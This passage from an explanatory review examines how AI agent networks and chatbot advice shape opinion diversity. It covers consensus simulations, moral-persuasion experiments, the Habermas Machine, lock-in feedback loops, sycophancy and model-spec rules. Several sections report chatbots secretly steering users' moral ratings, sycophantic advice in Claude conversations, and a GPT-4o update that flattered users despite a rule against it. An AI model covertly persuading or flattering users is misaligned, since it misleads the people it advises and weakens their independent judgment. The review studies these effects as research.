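In that experiment, the fully connected groups lost more variety than the small-world groups. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the agents' self-reported opinions. The agents in the fully connected groups also heard from four times as many others. Other studies appear to contradict one another more directly.

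Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that denser networks of AI agents agree faster. They had 20 agents discuss topics such as euthanasia and veganism for 80 rounds. In DeGroot learning, where people repeatedly average the opinions they hear, the time it takes for disagreement to halve is approximately:

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

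Each round multiplies disagreement by λ, a number between 0 and 1 that is generally lower in better-connected networks. Disagreement therefore halves in one round when λ is 0.5 and in about 6.6 rounds when λ is 0.9. The AI groups followed this formula closely.

The DeGroot model's weighted average of the agents' starting opinions failed to predict where their opinions would settle. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32 percent of the time, about as often as a random guess. The outcome depended largely on the topic. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that started against it tended to stay opposed. On veganism, the agents drifted towards approval.

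Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after receiving another agent's opinion, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final average opinion. In tests with 12 real AI agents, changing the network moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

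Both studies found that a group's final opinion depends mainly on the model and the topic. Yazici and colleagues also found that density affects how fast the group settles, which is compatible with that shared finding. In Dhayalkar's simulations, each agent also heard from only one neighbour per round, however many it had, so a denser network didn't give agents more opinions to consider in a round. This removed one of the usual effects of density.

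A small, steady bias eventually leads a population to the same belief wherever it starts. If each round of conversation raises average confidence in a claim by 0.03, a population that starts at 0.7 reaches certainty after 10 rounds, and one that starts at 0.3 gets there after 24. For four of the eight models in Dhayalkar's simulations, populations came to believe false claims. He also added agents that never stopped believing the truth. Even when they made up 10 percent of the population, they moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, though they often prevented the others from agreeing.

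In Zollman's models, by contrast, the speed of agreement can change the outcome, because a group that agrees too early stops testing one of the options. The agents in the discussions had nothing to test and received no new evidence, and most of them had the same bias, so a slower network could only delay the same result.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated Mason and Watts's map search with AI agents, using the same eight networks. At first, the network made no clear difference. The agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so early on they had little to learn from one another.

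He and his colleagues then added a sentence telling agents to choose their first spot at random. Groups in networks with shorter paths now scored higher over the whole game, as Mason and Watts's human groups had done. A network can spread useful discoveries only if its members have made different ones. Adding the sentence raised the average score by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice among the eight networks made a difference of less than 3 points.

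Shorter paths no longer helped by the final round. The agents had gathered in the same area by then, so the groups' scores no longer depended on the network. A study that looked only at the last round would have missed the network effect that appears when every round is counted.

### What AI groups can show about people

Because experiments with networks of people are expensive, Yazici and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could replace the people. Their agents did not settle on the average that the DeGroot model predicts. This does not rule them out as substitutes, since the model also fails to explain some experiments with people. The more serious problem is that AI groups differ from human groups in the features that determine whether a group keeps exploring.

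In He and colleagues' experiment, agents told to start at random copied their neighbours more often than people did. They chose a spot close to a neighbour's previous choice 86 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the people in the original study. People's copying was also more closely associated with high scores. By the last round, agents were 2 to 3 squares apart on average, while people were about 10 apart. An experiment with these agents would therefore exaggerate how quickly a human group runs out of different ideas.

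The pilot with personas showed that giving agents human backgrounds does not solve this. Models can also be wrong about what people with those backgrounds think. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overestimated concern among less concerned groups and underestimated it among more concerned groups, which made Americans' opinions look more alike than they are. The models also predicted the same differences between men and women across racial and ethnic groups, which was right for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans. A government that relied on such predictions instead of asking people could miss a disagreement it needed to know about.

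AI groups are more useful for finding out whether a proposed cause can produce an effect. By changing one sentence in the instructions, He and colleagues showed that identical starting points can hide the effect of a network. Researchers could test the same idea on people, for example by having a group begin a search from one shared suggestion or from several different ones. AI groups also provide direct evidence about AI systems that work together. If a hospital asked five copies of one model whether to continue treatment, their agreement would not amount to five independent opinions, and letting them discuss the case first would probably make them even less independent.

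## What AI advice does to people's moral and political opinions

Chatbots can narrow a society's range of opinions only if people ask them moral and political questions and change their minds afterwards, however similar the chatbots' answers are.

### How many people ask

Few Americans consult AI about how to vote. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 21 percent said they had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent said they had used it or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults, and only 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The first poll included people who only planned to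 use AI, which may explain part of the gap. In a March survey of 1,000 adults, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63 percent were uncomfortable with letting one help them choose a candidate.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses conversation data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation and more than a fifth an analysis or summary, but only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about a fifth compared with states that voted later, so people seem to ask about politics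 more when they have a decision to make.

People ask for advice about private life far more often than about politics. In about 6 percent of the conversations Anthropic sampled, people asked for personal guidance. That is roughly 400 times the share that ended in political advice (3 percent of half a percent). The two counts use different definitions and cover different users, so the ratio is very rough. Still, it suggests that a shared advisor would influence people's moral views mostly through questions about parents, partners and jobs.

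Americans who use chatbots also rely on only a few of them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 44 percent used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, while one in ten or fewer used Grok, Claude or Character.ai. Thirteen percent got news from chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Half of adults, including roughly three quarters of those aged 65 and over, use no chatbot and so still form their opinions without one.

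### Average opinion and disagreement

Most experiments on AI advice report how far it moves people's opinions on average. The average can move without people agreeing more. In the invented example below, advice in favour of an action raises support by 20 percentage points among those who hear it, and advice against lowers support by the same amount. Disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random take different sides, which is 2p(1 − p) if p is the share in favour.

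| Support before | Advice | Support after | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Everyone hears "yes" | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| 30% | Everyone hears "yes" | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| 50% | Half hear "yes", half hear "no" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same advice reduces disagreement in the first row and increases it in the second, where it raises support for a minority view. In the third row, the chatbot changes many people's minds, but the population remains evenly divided. Researchers therefore can't infer convergence from an average shift unless they also know where people started and whether everyone got the same advice.

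### Experiments on moral advice

Early versions of ChatGPT gave the kind of advice in the third row. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that the chatbot's advice was inconsistent but swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and that they underestimated its influence. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument. The follow-up attributes this to the dilemma itself, not to the chatbot's skill at arguing. People may follow the advice because they want somebody to settle a hard choice for them.

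People may be less likely to follow an AI's moral advice when it gives a bad argument than when it gives none. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice, and people seldom followed advice with poor reasons.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with a total of 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's did. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant to the advice, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more easily influenced by either source, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. A daughter deciding about her dying mother may feel both strong emotion and a strong fear of being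 wrong, so we can't predict from these results how much the advice would influence her.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) shows that chatbots can also push people apart. In an experiment with 274 people, one group used a chatbot with deontological principles, which judge actions by duties and rules. Another used a chatbot with utilitarian principles, which judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, and a control group used neither. The deontological chatbot raised its users' deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group and lowered their utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised its users' utilitarian inclination by 0.67 but did not clearly change their deontological inclination.

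These effects are large. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations moves the average person past about three quarters of the control group. Users of the two chatbots were roughly 1.4 standard deviations apart in their utilitarian inclination. If everyone used the same chatbot, the whole society would move in one direction, whereas a society divided between the two would become more polarized.

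### A chatbot that pushed people towards the middle

Opinions can stay changed for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly meant to change their ratings. For another four, they talked about other subjects with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it pushed everyone towards the middle of the scale.

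| Ratings | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started below 5, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Started above 5, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

These figures come from the 26 participants who had ratings on both sides of the midpoint. The gap between their high and low ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3, so this chatbot brought moral ratings closer together on average. Participants found it no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they did not notice what it was doing.

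But the ratings within each set became more varied. The standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 2.0 for the ratings that started low and from 0.8 to 1.2 for those that started high. Some of this increase was inevitable, because grouping ratings by their starting values makes each set unusually uniform at first. The sets also mix different scenarios, so the averages cannot show whether people came to agree about any particular act.

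Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing twice. The steady average in the neutral condition does not rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings that could have moved in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, which earlier research found to fade within about three days. Their experiment did not test this comparison because it had no human persuader. AI advice had a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

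People may also change what they say more readily than what they do. *Tailored to you* describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI advice nor human advice changed people's behaviour when their choices had real payoffs. This difference matters because, in the bandit models, a group learns from what its members do. If families all came to express the same opinion about hospice care but kept making different choices, society would still learn how each choice turned out.

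### Political persuasion and writing assistants

Language models can also change people's political and factual beliefs. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalized conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They cite another experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about the people it was addressing. Talking people out of a conspiracy theory probably reduces disagreement, since it usually moves a minority towards the majority's view, and few people would regret that. Persuasiveness in debate could increase or reduce disagreement, because a model can argue for either side.

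Instructing a model to persuade does not always affect what its users believe. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who used GPT-4, Claude or Mistral to research issues that concerned British voters learned as much as people who used a search engine. In follow-up experiments, telling the models to flatter or persuade users had no detectable effect on the beliefs users formed. This result may differ from Teng's because these people were looking for facts, while Teng's participants were discussing a rating that no fact could settle. The same researchers surveyed British voters a week after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13 percent of eligible voters may have used AI for information relevant to their choice.

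Writing assistants can influence people who never asked for advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as evidence that a model can influence the opinions of people who write with it. Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. An assistant that favours one side pushes all its users in the same direction, as in the first two rows of the example, so whether it reduces disagreement depends on which side already has the majority. It may also reach more people than a chatbot's advice, because others read what its users write and may take it for the users' considered opinion.

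### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system that is meant to help people agree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and it works in four steps:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and a simulated vote selects one.
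4. The members criticize the selected statement, and the system revises it.

More than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also reports that groups approved more of the revised statements than of the first ones and were less divided afterwards. Unlike most experiments on moral advice, this one measured disagreement, but only within groups. Groups that settle on different positions still disagree with one another.

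The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, does not guarantee a minority this influence in every case. Suppose that three members of a group slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two find A unacceptable but would accept B. The rule picks A because a majority prefers it, and ignores how strongly the minority objects.

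An objection can also remain in a group statement after people have stopped holding it. The statement may accurately report that some members considered a practice cruel, even though those members no longer insist that it is. To keep an alternative available for testing, a society needs people who still believe in it strongly enough to live by it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection from Volpe (2025), that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that designers already adopt a view of what deliberation is for when they choose a target, training data and voting method. The models of transient diversity suggest another reason for caution, because the Habermas Machine looks for common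 ground among the opinions people already hold, and a group can find it without anyone having tried the alternatives. On the other hand, people who have misunderstood one another may need only a clear statement to discover that they agree, and nobody would learn anything if their dispute continued.

Later work has looked for ways to involve more people. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Tessler and colleagues described a three-way conflict in 2026 between broad participation, high-quality discussion and equality. *Habermolt* identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, since participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but groups of AI agents have usually started with less variety than human groups.

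### How feedback could lock in a false belief

A society's chatbots learn from the people they influence. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop could lead to lock-in, which they define as a set of beliefs becoming dominant and very hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, one AI and many users try to estimate the same quantity. Every round, each user gets new evidence by measuring the quantity, with some random error. The AI combines the users' opinions and reports the result, and the users combine that report with their own measurements.

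The trouble is that users treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. The AI, in turn, learns from opinions that it has helped to form. Both count the same evidence repeatedly. The population locks in a false belief when

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything people observe later, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong value. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cause lock-in.

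With a million users, trust levels just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. That makes lock-in seem almost unavoidable if trust stays constant as the number of users grows, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it need not. If the AI gives a million users together no more weight than it would give one average user, its trust in each is one millionth. The left side of the formula then equals the users' trust in the AI, so lock-in happens only if they trust it more than themselves. People who check the AI's answers against the world, or an AI with its own sources of evidence, could also weaken the loop.

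Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four questions from a Reddit debating forum. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarized what the agents believed. In every run, the agents converged near one end of an opinion scale from 0 to 1. On one question, they started almost evenly divided and ended at about 0.9. AI agents give up their starting opinions more easily than people do, so the simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in but not that it would do so among human users.

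### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues' evidence about people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI models over about a year. They studied only the users' messages. They extracted millions of concepts from these messages and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts into broader clusters. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

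Their main measure of diversity depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts:

diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of the tree ÷ size of the smallest shared cluster]) / log(size of the tree)

In a tree of a million concepts, the measure is 1 if the smallest cluster containing two concepts is typically the whole tree, 0.5 if it is typically a cluster of 1,000, and 0 if the two concepts are always identical.

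The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The results were more consistent when the website switched to a new version of a model, with the trend in diversity turning downwards at all three switches for which data were available. Qiu and colleagues took these sudden changes as evidence that the new versions were the cause, because most other influences change gradually.

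They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check whether the change came merely from different people using the site. After version updates, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the main result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). They call their evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops occurred. For example, people may use a new version for different tasks without having changed their beliefs.

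The measure also captures which subjects people raise, not their opinions about them. Two people who ask about euthanasia may want opposite laws, so a population that discussed only euthanasia could still be deeply divided. But a fall in the variety of subjects could harm collective moral inquiry, because people would not examine the practices they never discussed.

### Similar style, same content

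The largest study of AI's effect on written variety is about style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. Part of the study tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. In all three, the complexity of the writing varied less between texts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

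A rise in AI-written text also predicted a later fall in variety among the stories and the abstracts. It did not among the news articles, perhaps because editors already enforce a common style. Variety among the abstracts had been falling before ChatGPT appeared, and then fell faster. These comparisons over time cannot rule out other causes.

Sourati and colleagues had language models polish texts that people had written. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the collection of texts. The meaning changed little. In 87 percent of cases, the original and polished versions had a similarity score above 0.95.

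So a person can let an AI rewrite a letter about assisted dying and still express roughly the same opinion. But similarity scores can miss small changes that matter in moral arguments, such as the difference between "we must" and "we may". The polished texts also contained weaker signs of who had written them. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting strengthened patterns associated with dominant groups and suppressed other patterns. Readers may then find it harder to tell that an objection comes from a nurse, a believer or someone who has lived under the practice, even when its content is intact.

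### Flattery and personalization

Chatbots that agree with their users make opinions less likely to converge, as in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. People with opposite views may even end up further apart when a chatbot tells each of them they are right. *Tailored to you* describes a benchmark by Cheng and others in which several language models gave more sycophantic (excessively agreeable) advice than people did.

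Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was also higher when users disputed what Claude told them, at 18 percent compared with 9 percent when they did not. People with the firmest convictions may therefore be among those whose views a chatbot is least likely to change, and they are also the most likely to keep an unpopular practice going.

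Developers are trying to make chatbots less sycophantic, for good reasons. Anthropic trained later models on examples of relationship advice, and in tests on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the version before it. If a chatbot replaces flattery with a frank opinion, each user may get better advice. But if it gives everyone the same opinion, their views may also become more alike, which could remove some of a society's protection against premature convergence.

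Flattery is a poor way to preserve disagreement, because people whose chatbot always agrees with them have less reason to test their opinions. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that fitting an AI to each user's preferences only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their model produces lock-in with any number of people, so each user could become stuck in a different mistake.

The personalized advice in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations was tailored to people's circumstances. Two families would get different advice because only one has a night nurse. A chatbot that adapts to its users' opinions would instead give them different advice because one family already favours hospice and the other treatment. Both kinds of personalization preserve variety, but only the first gives people information they lacked.

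It is also unclear how much real personalization divides people. Qiu and colleagues note that some studies of recommendation systems, which select videos or posts for each user, found echo chambers while others did not, and that reviews of this research are inconclusive. The experiments with British voters count against a strong effect, since instructions to flatter did not change what people came to believe.

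### What it would take to detect convergence

None of these studies shows that AI advice has caused a lasting fall in moral disagreement across a population. Teng and colleagues found lasting changes, but in a few dozen people whose chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Tessler and colleagues found less division, but within groups using a tool built to reduce it. Qiu and colleagues followed a large population, but measured the concepts people mentioned and could not establish the cause of the change.

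A change in the spread of opinions is much harder to detect than a change in the average. By standard formulas, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 32 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.7 standard deviations. It needs about 2,800 in each for the same chance of detecting a 10 percent fall in variance, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. Most experiments on moral advice are far too small to detect a fall that small.

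Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run such trials by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot. Outside researchers could do it with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers. With either method, researchers would have to ask the same people the same moral questions before the trial and again months later. Even then, people in the two groups would talk to one another, and opinions that started with a chatbot would reach people who had never used it. To measure the effect on a whole society, researchers would have to assign many entire towns or schools to different advisors.

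## Design and governance choices that could keep disagreement useful

Developers and governments would have to choose protective measures before anyone knows whether AI advice reduces moral disagreement across a society, so those measures should do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. In 2023, two philosophers of science reviewed the mechanisms that preserve transient diversity in network models and asked which ones real research communities should adopt. They judged each mechanism by whether it produces useful variety, whether anyone can carry it out, and whether it is ethical.

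### Mechanisms that work only in the models

Withholding results from colleagues protects a group in Zollman's simulations. But scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do it, so a community would have to hold fewer conferences or slow down its journals to limit sharing. Researchers also often can't tell in advance whether a problem is hard enough to justify the delay. The two philosophers therefore reject withholding results. It would be even harder to defend on moral questions, because it would mean keeping one family from hearing what another went through.

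Moderate stubbornness helps, and so does mild confirmation bias, the tendency to engage more with evidence that fits one's beliefs. Too much of either can leave a community permanently divided. Stubborn scientists who reject a sound consensus can also damage public trust, and such deep-seated traits are hard to adjust. The philosophers therefore advise against promoting either trait.

In some models, variety lasts longer because a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalized one. Ignoring that evidence is unjust, so the philosophers instead suggest promoting the work of people whom others overlook. A developer could apply this by ensuring that answers about dying at home draw on what nurses, disabled people and bereaved relatives report.

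A short period of isolation is easier to justify than a permanent limit on sharing. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately on images of a black hole. Each developed its own method, tried it on test data and then applied it to the real observations. The teams then compared their images for the first time and found them similar. Their agreement was stronger evidence because no team could have copied another's mistake. The teams varied their methods but not their theories, so the case supports independent checking more directly than preserving rival views.

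The philosophers prefer that funding bodies give most of their money to the most promising research and reserve a smaller share for less promising ideas. Where experts disagree about what is promising, a funder could use a lottery that gives favoured projects better odds. Scientists who take on riskier projects might deserve extra compensation, since they are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

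Medical ethics limits this measure because the principle of equipoise allows doctors to enroll patients in a trial only when they are uncertain which treatment is better. But if doctors as a group disagree, a funder can support each side in testing the treatment it believes in. Families could learn about end-of-life care in a similar way. A health service could pay for home hospice in districts where many families want it, keep hospital care available, and publish how relatives judged both a year later. No family would have to accept care it thought worse. The relatives' judgments would also provide evidence from experience, which a chatbot can't supply by changing how it answers.

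### Laying out several reasonable positions

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means answering from the values or perspective a user asks for. Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, calls for something close to Overton pluralism. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and divide its attention among these views "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

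That last rule works against new practices. Suppose that 95 percent of families favour hospital care and 5 percent favour an unusual kind of home care. If a chatbot divided a 400-word answer by acceptance alone, the home care would get 20 words. There would also be little evidence to justify giving it more space, because hardly anyone has tried it. A practice that many people tested and abandoned may have equally little acceptance, but a society has much less to learn from testing it again. A better rule would have the chatbot explain whether a view is unpopular because it failed or because few people have tried it.

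The usual objection to presenting several positions is that it can create false balance, making a weak view look as respectable as a strong one. OpenAI tried to avoid this by making exceptions for clear wrongs. Its model should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and it should not feign neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. These exceptions prevent needless delay, but somebody has to decide which wrongs are clear. A company that wrote such a list in 1700 would probably have left slavery off it. The list therefore needs regular review, and people need to be able to challenge it.

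A list of options can also narrow a society's search. If every family hears about the same three kinds of care, few will think of a fourth. The data scientists in Brackbill and Centola's fully connected groups had a similar problem because nearly all of them saw the same four models.

The case for this measure rests mostly on argument. *More Isn't Always Better* provides the closest experimental support, finding that one dissenting AI advisor weakened the pressure to conform. This evidence is only indirect, because a dissenting advisor that holds a position may affect people differently from one neutral advisor that describes several.

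### Adapting to a user's values

Steerable pluralism can help people with different values make different choices for good reasons. In the earlier example, two families agreed about the benefits of hospice and hospital care but weighed comfort against time together differently. An advisor that applied each family's weights would recommend hospice to the first and hospital care to the second. Both practices would continue, and other families could see the results. An advisor that used one set of weights for everybody would give at least one of these families bad advice.

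This differs from telling people what they already think. The first family might have favoured the hospital until it compared the options against its own values. A chatbot that adapted to the family's initial opinion would have missed the mistake.

The main danger is fragmentation. If people's chatbots always reason from their existing values, they may never learn why others have different ones, and they may want to reconsider their own. Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations support adapting advice to people's circumstances, but they don't include values, so the support for adapting advice to values comes from argument.

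Companies that build products on a model can also choose its perspective without telling the user. In one OpenAI example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion gets a firm "No". OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allowed this, but not where people expect objectivity, particularly in its own ChatGPT. A population needs to know which perspectives it is hearing to benefit from a variety of advisors. Otherwise, people may mistake the developer's opinion for a neutral judgment.

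### Matching the spread of public opinion

Suppose 70 percent of a population supports assisted dying and 30 percent opposes it. A chatbot with distributional pluralism would answer "yes" to about 70 percent of the people who asked and "no" to the rest. Even if everyone followed the advice, the population would remain as divided as before.

That is also a weakness, because the chatbot would reproduce the same division every year, whatever people learned in the meantime. It would also be bad for individuals, since a family's advice would depend on chance. A funding lottery avoids this problem because it chooses among projects whose researchers already believe in them.

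The chatbot could instead tell every user that 70 percent of people support assisted dying and explain the main reasons on both sides. That would be more honest, though it might encourage some people to join the majority.

Matching opinion is also hard to do well. Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that training models to be helpful and safe can make their answers less representative of the spread of human opinion. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* later found that models made Americans look more alike than they are. Developers could correct such errors with good surveys, but many communities have never answered one. Unlike the simulated agents who received randomized advice, a person who receives a random moral verdict usually can't check whether it suits them.

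### Declining to give a verdict

A chatbot that gives no verdict can still influence people through the facts it selects. OpenAI counted selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering a user. It also treated refusing to discuss a controversial subject as a kind of agenda, because silence favours the existing view.

The rules show how a model might withhold a verdict without abandoning the user. In one example, a user who has grown unsure about a partner asks whether to end the relationship. The recommended reply is to leave the decision to the user and ask when the feelings began to change. This could help someone who has weeks to decide, but it would help less if a daughter were asking at five in the morning because her mother was gasping for breath. She would need to know whom to call and what would relieve her mother's distress, and a chatbot should answer those questions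 directly.

People who get no verdict may also turn to a more opinionated chatbot or do whatever their hospital normally does. Withholding verdicts then protects current practice rather than a variety of practices.

Experiments give some support for having chatbots leave out moral advice. Krügel and colleagues found that a chatbot's moral advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument, so leaving out the advice should remove at least that influence. But people's own decisions would not necessarily be more varied or better informed.

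### Slower and local training

Acemoglu and colleagues' mathematical model supports using AI systems that update slowly, or that learn about each topic from the people who have evidence on it. This support comes entirely from the model. A system that updates slowly would also be late to report the results of new practices. Local systems require more money and data, and one trained on a single religious community might mainly repeat the views of its most prolific writers.

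A developer could update an AI advisor with some kinds of information faster than others. New evidence about a pain drug should reach people quickly, but a recent shift in online opinion about assisted dying could wait, because some of that opinion may repeat what earlier chatbots told people.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, now organizes its rules around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it predicts people want to hear.

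This default discourages flattery and lets people ask for other perspectives. But few people who want a verdict are likely to ask for an unfamiliar point of view, so the default answer will reach far more people than the alternatives.

OpenAI also wants its models to rely less on literal instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Good judgment can fit advice to a person's circumstances, but when millions of people's instructions leave a question open, the same model decides how to handle it for all of them.

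The revised rules guard against this. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model should point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For instance, it can suggest that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

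Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The angry email fits that criticism, because most people would agree that a warning there is harmless. Ending a parent's treatment is a harder case, because warning someone that they may regret it could itself push them towards continuing.

Anthropic addresses the effect on society more directly in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to remember that, because it talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well and to avoid outcomes such as excessive dependence on AI and people's views becoming more alike. By default, Claude should also keep its opinions on divisive issues such as abortion to itself, as many professionals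 do with the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for similar behaviour on contested questions, with somewhat different emphases. In 2025, OpenAI justified its rule mainly by individual autonomy, since forming opinions is part of who a person is. It added that an AI assistant should help humanity and not shape it. Anthropic explicitly mentions the combined effect of many conversations. The difference matters because a chatbot could respect each user's autonomy and still describe a question to everyone in the same terms. To avoid homogenization, a company has to compare answers across users as well as check each answer individually.

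The companies also guide their models differently. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a specific rule than whether it has a particular character. A model that acts from good character may handle unusual cases better, but the same character also influences millions of people.

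Publishing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic despite a rule against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow the revised rules either.

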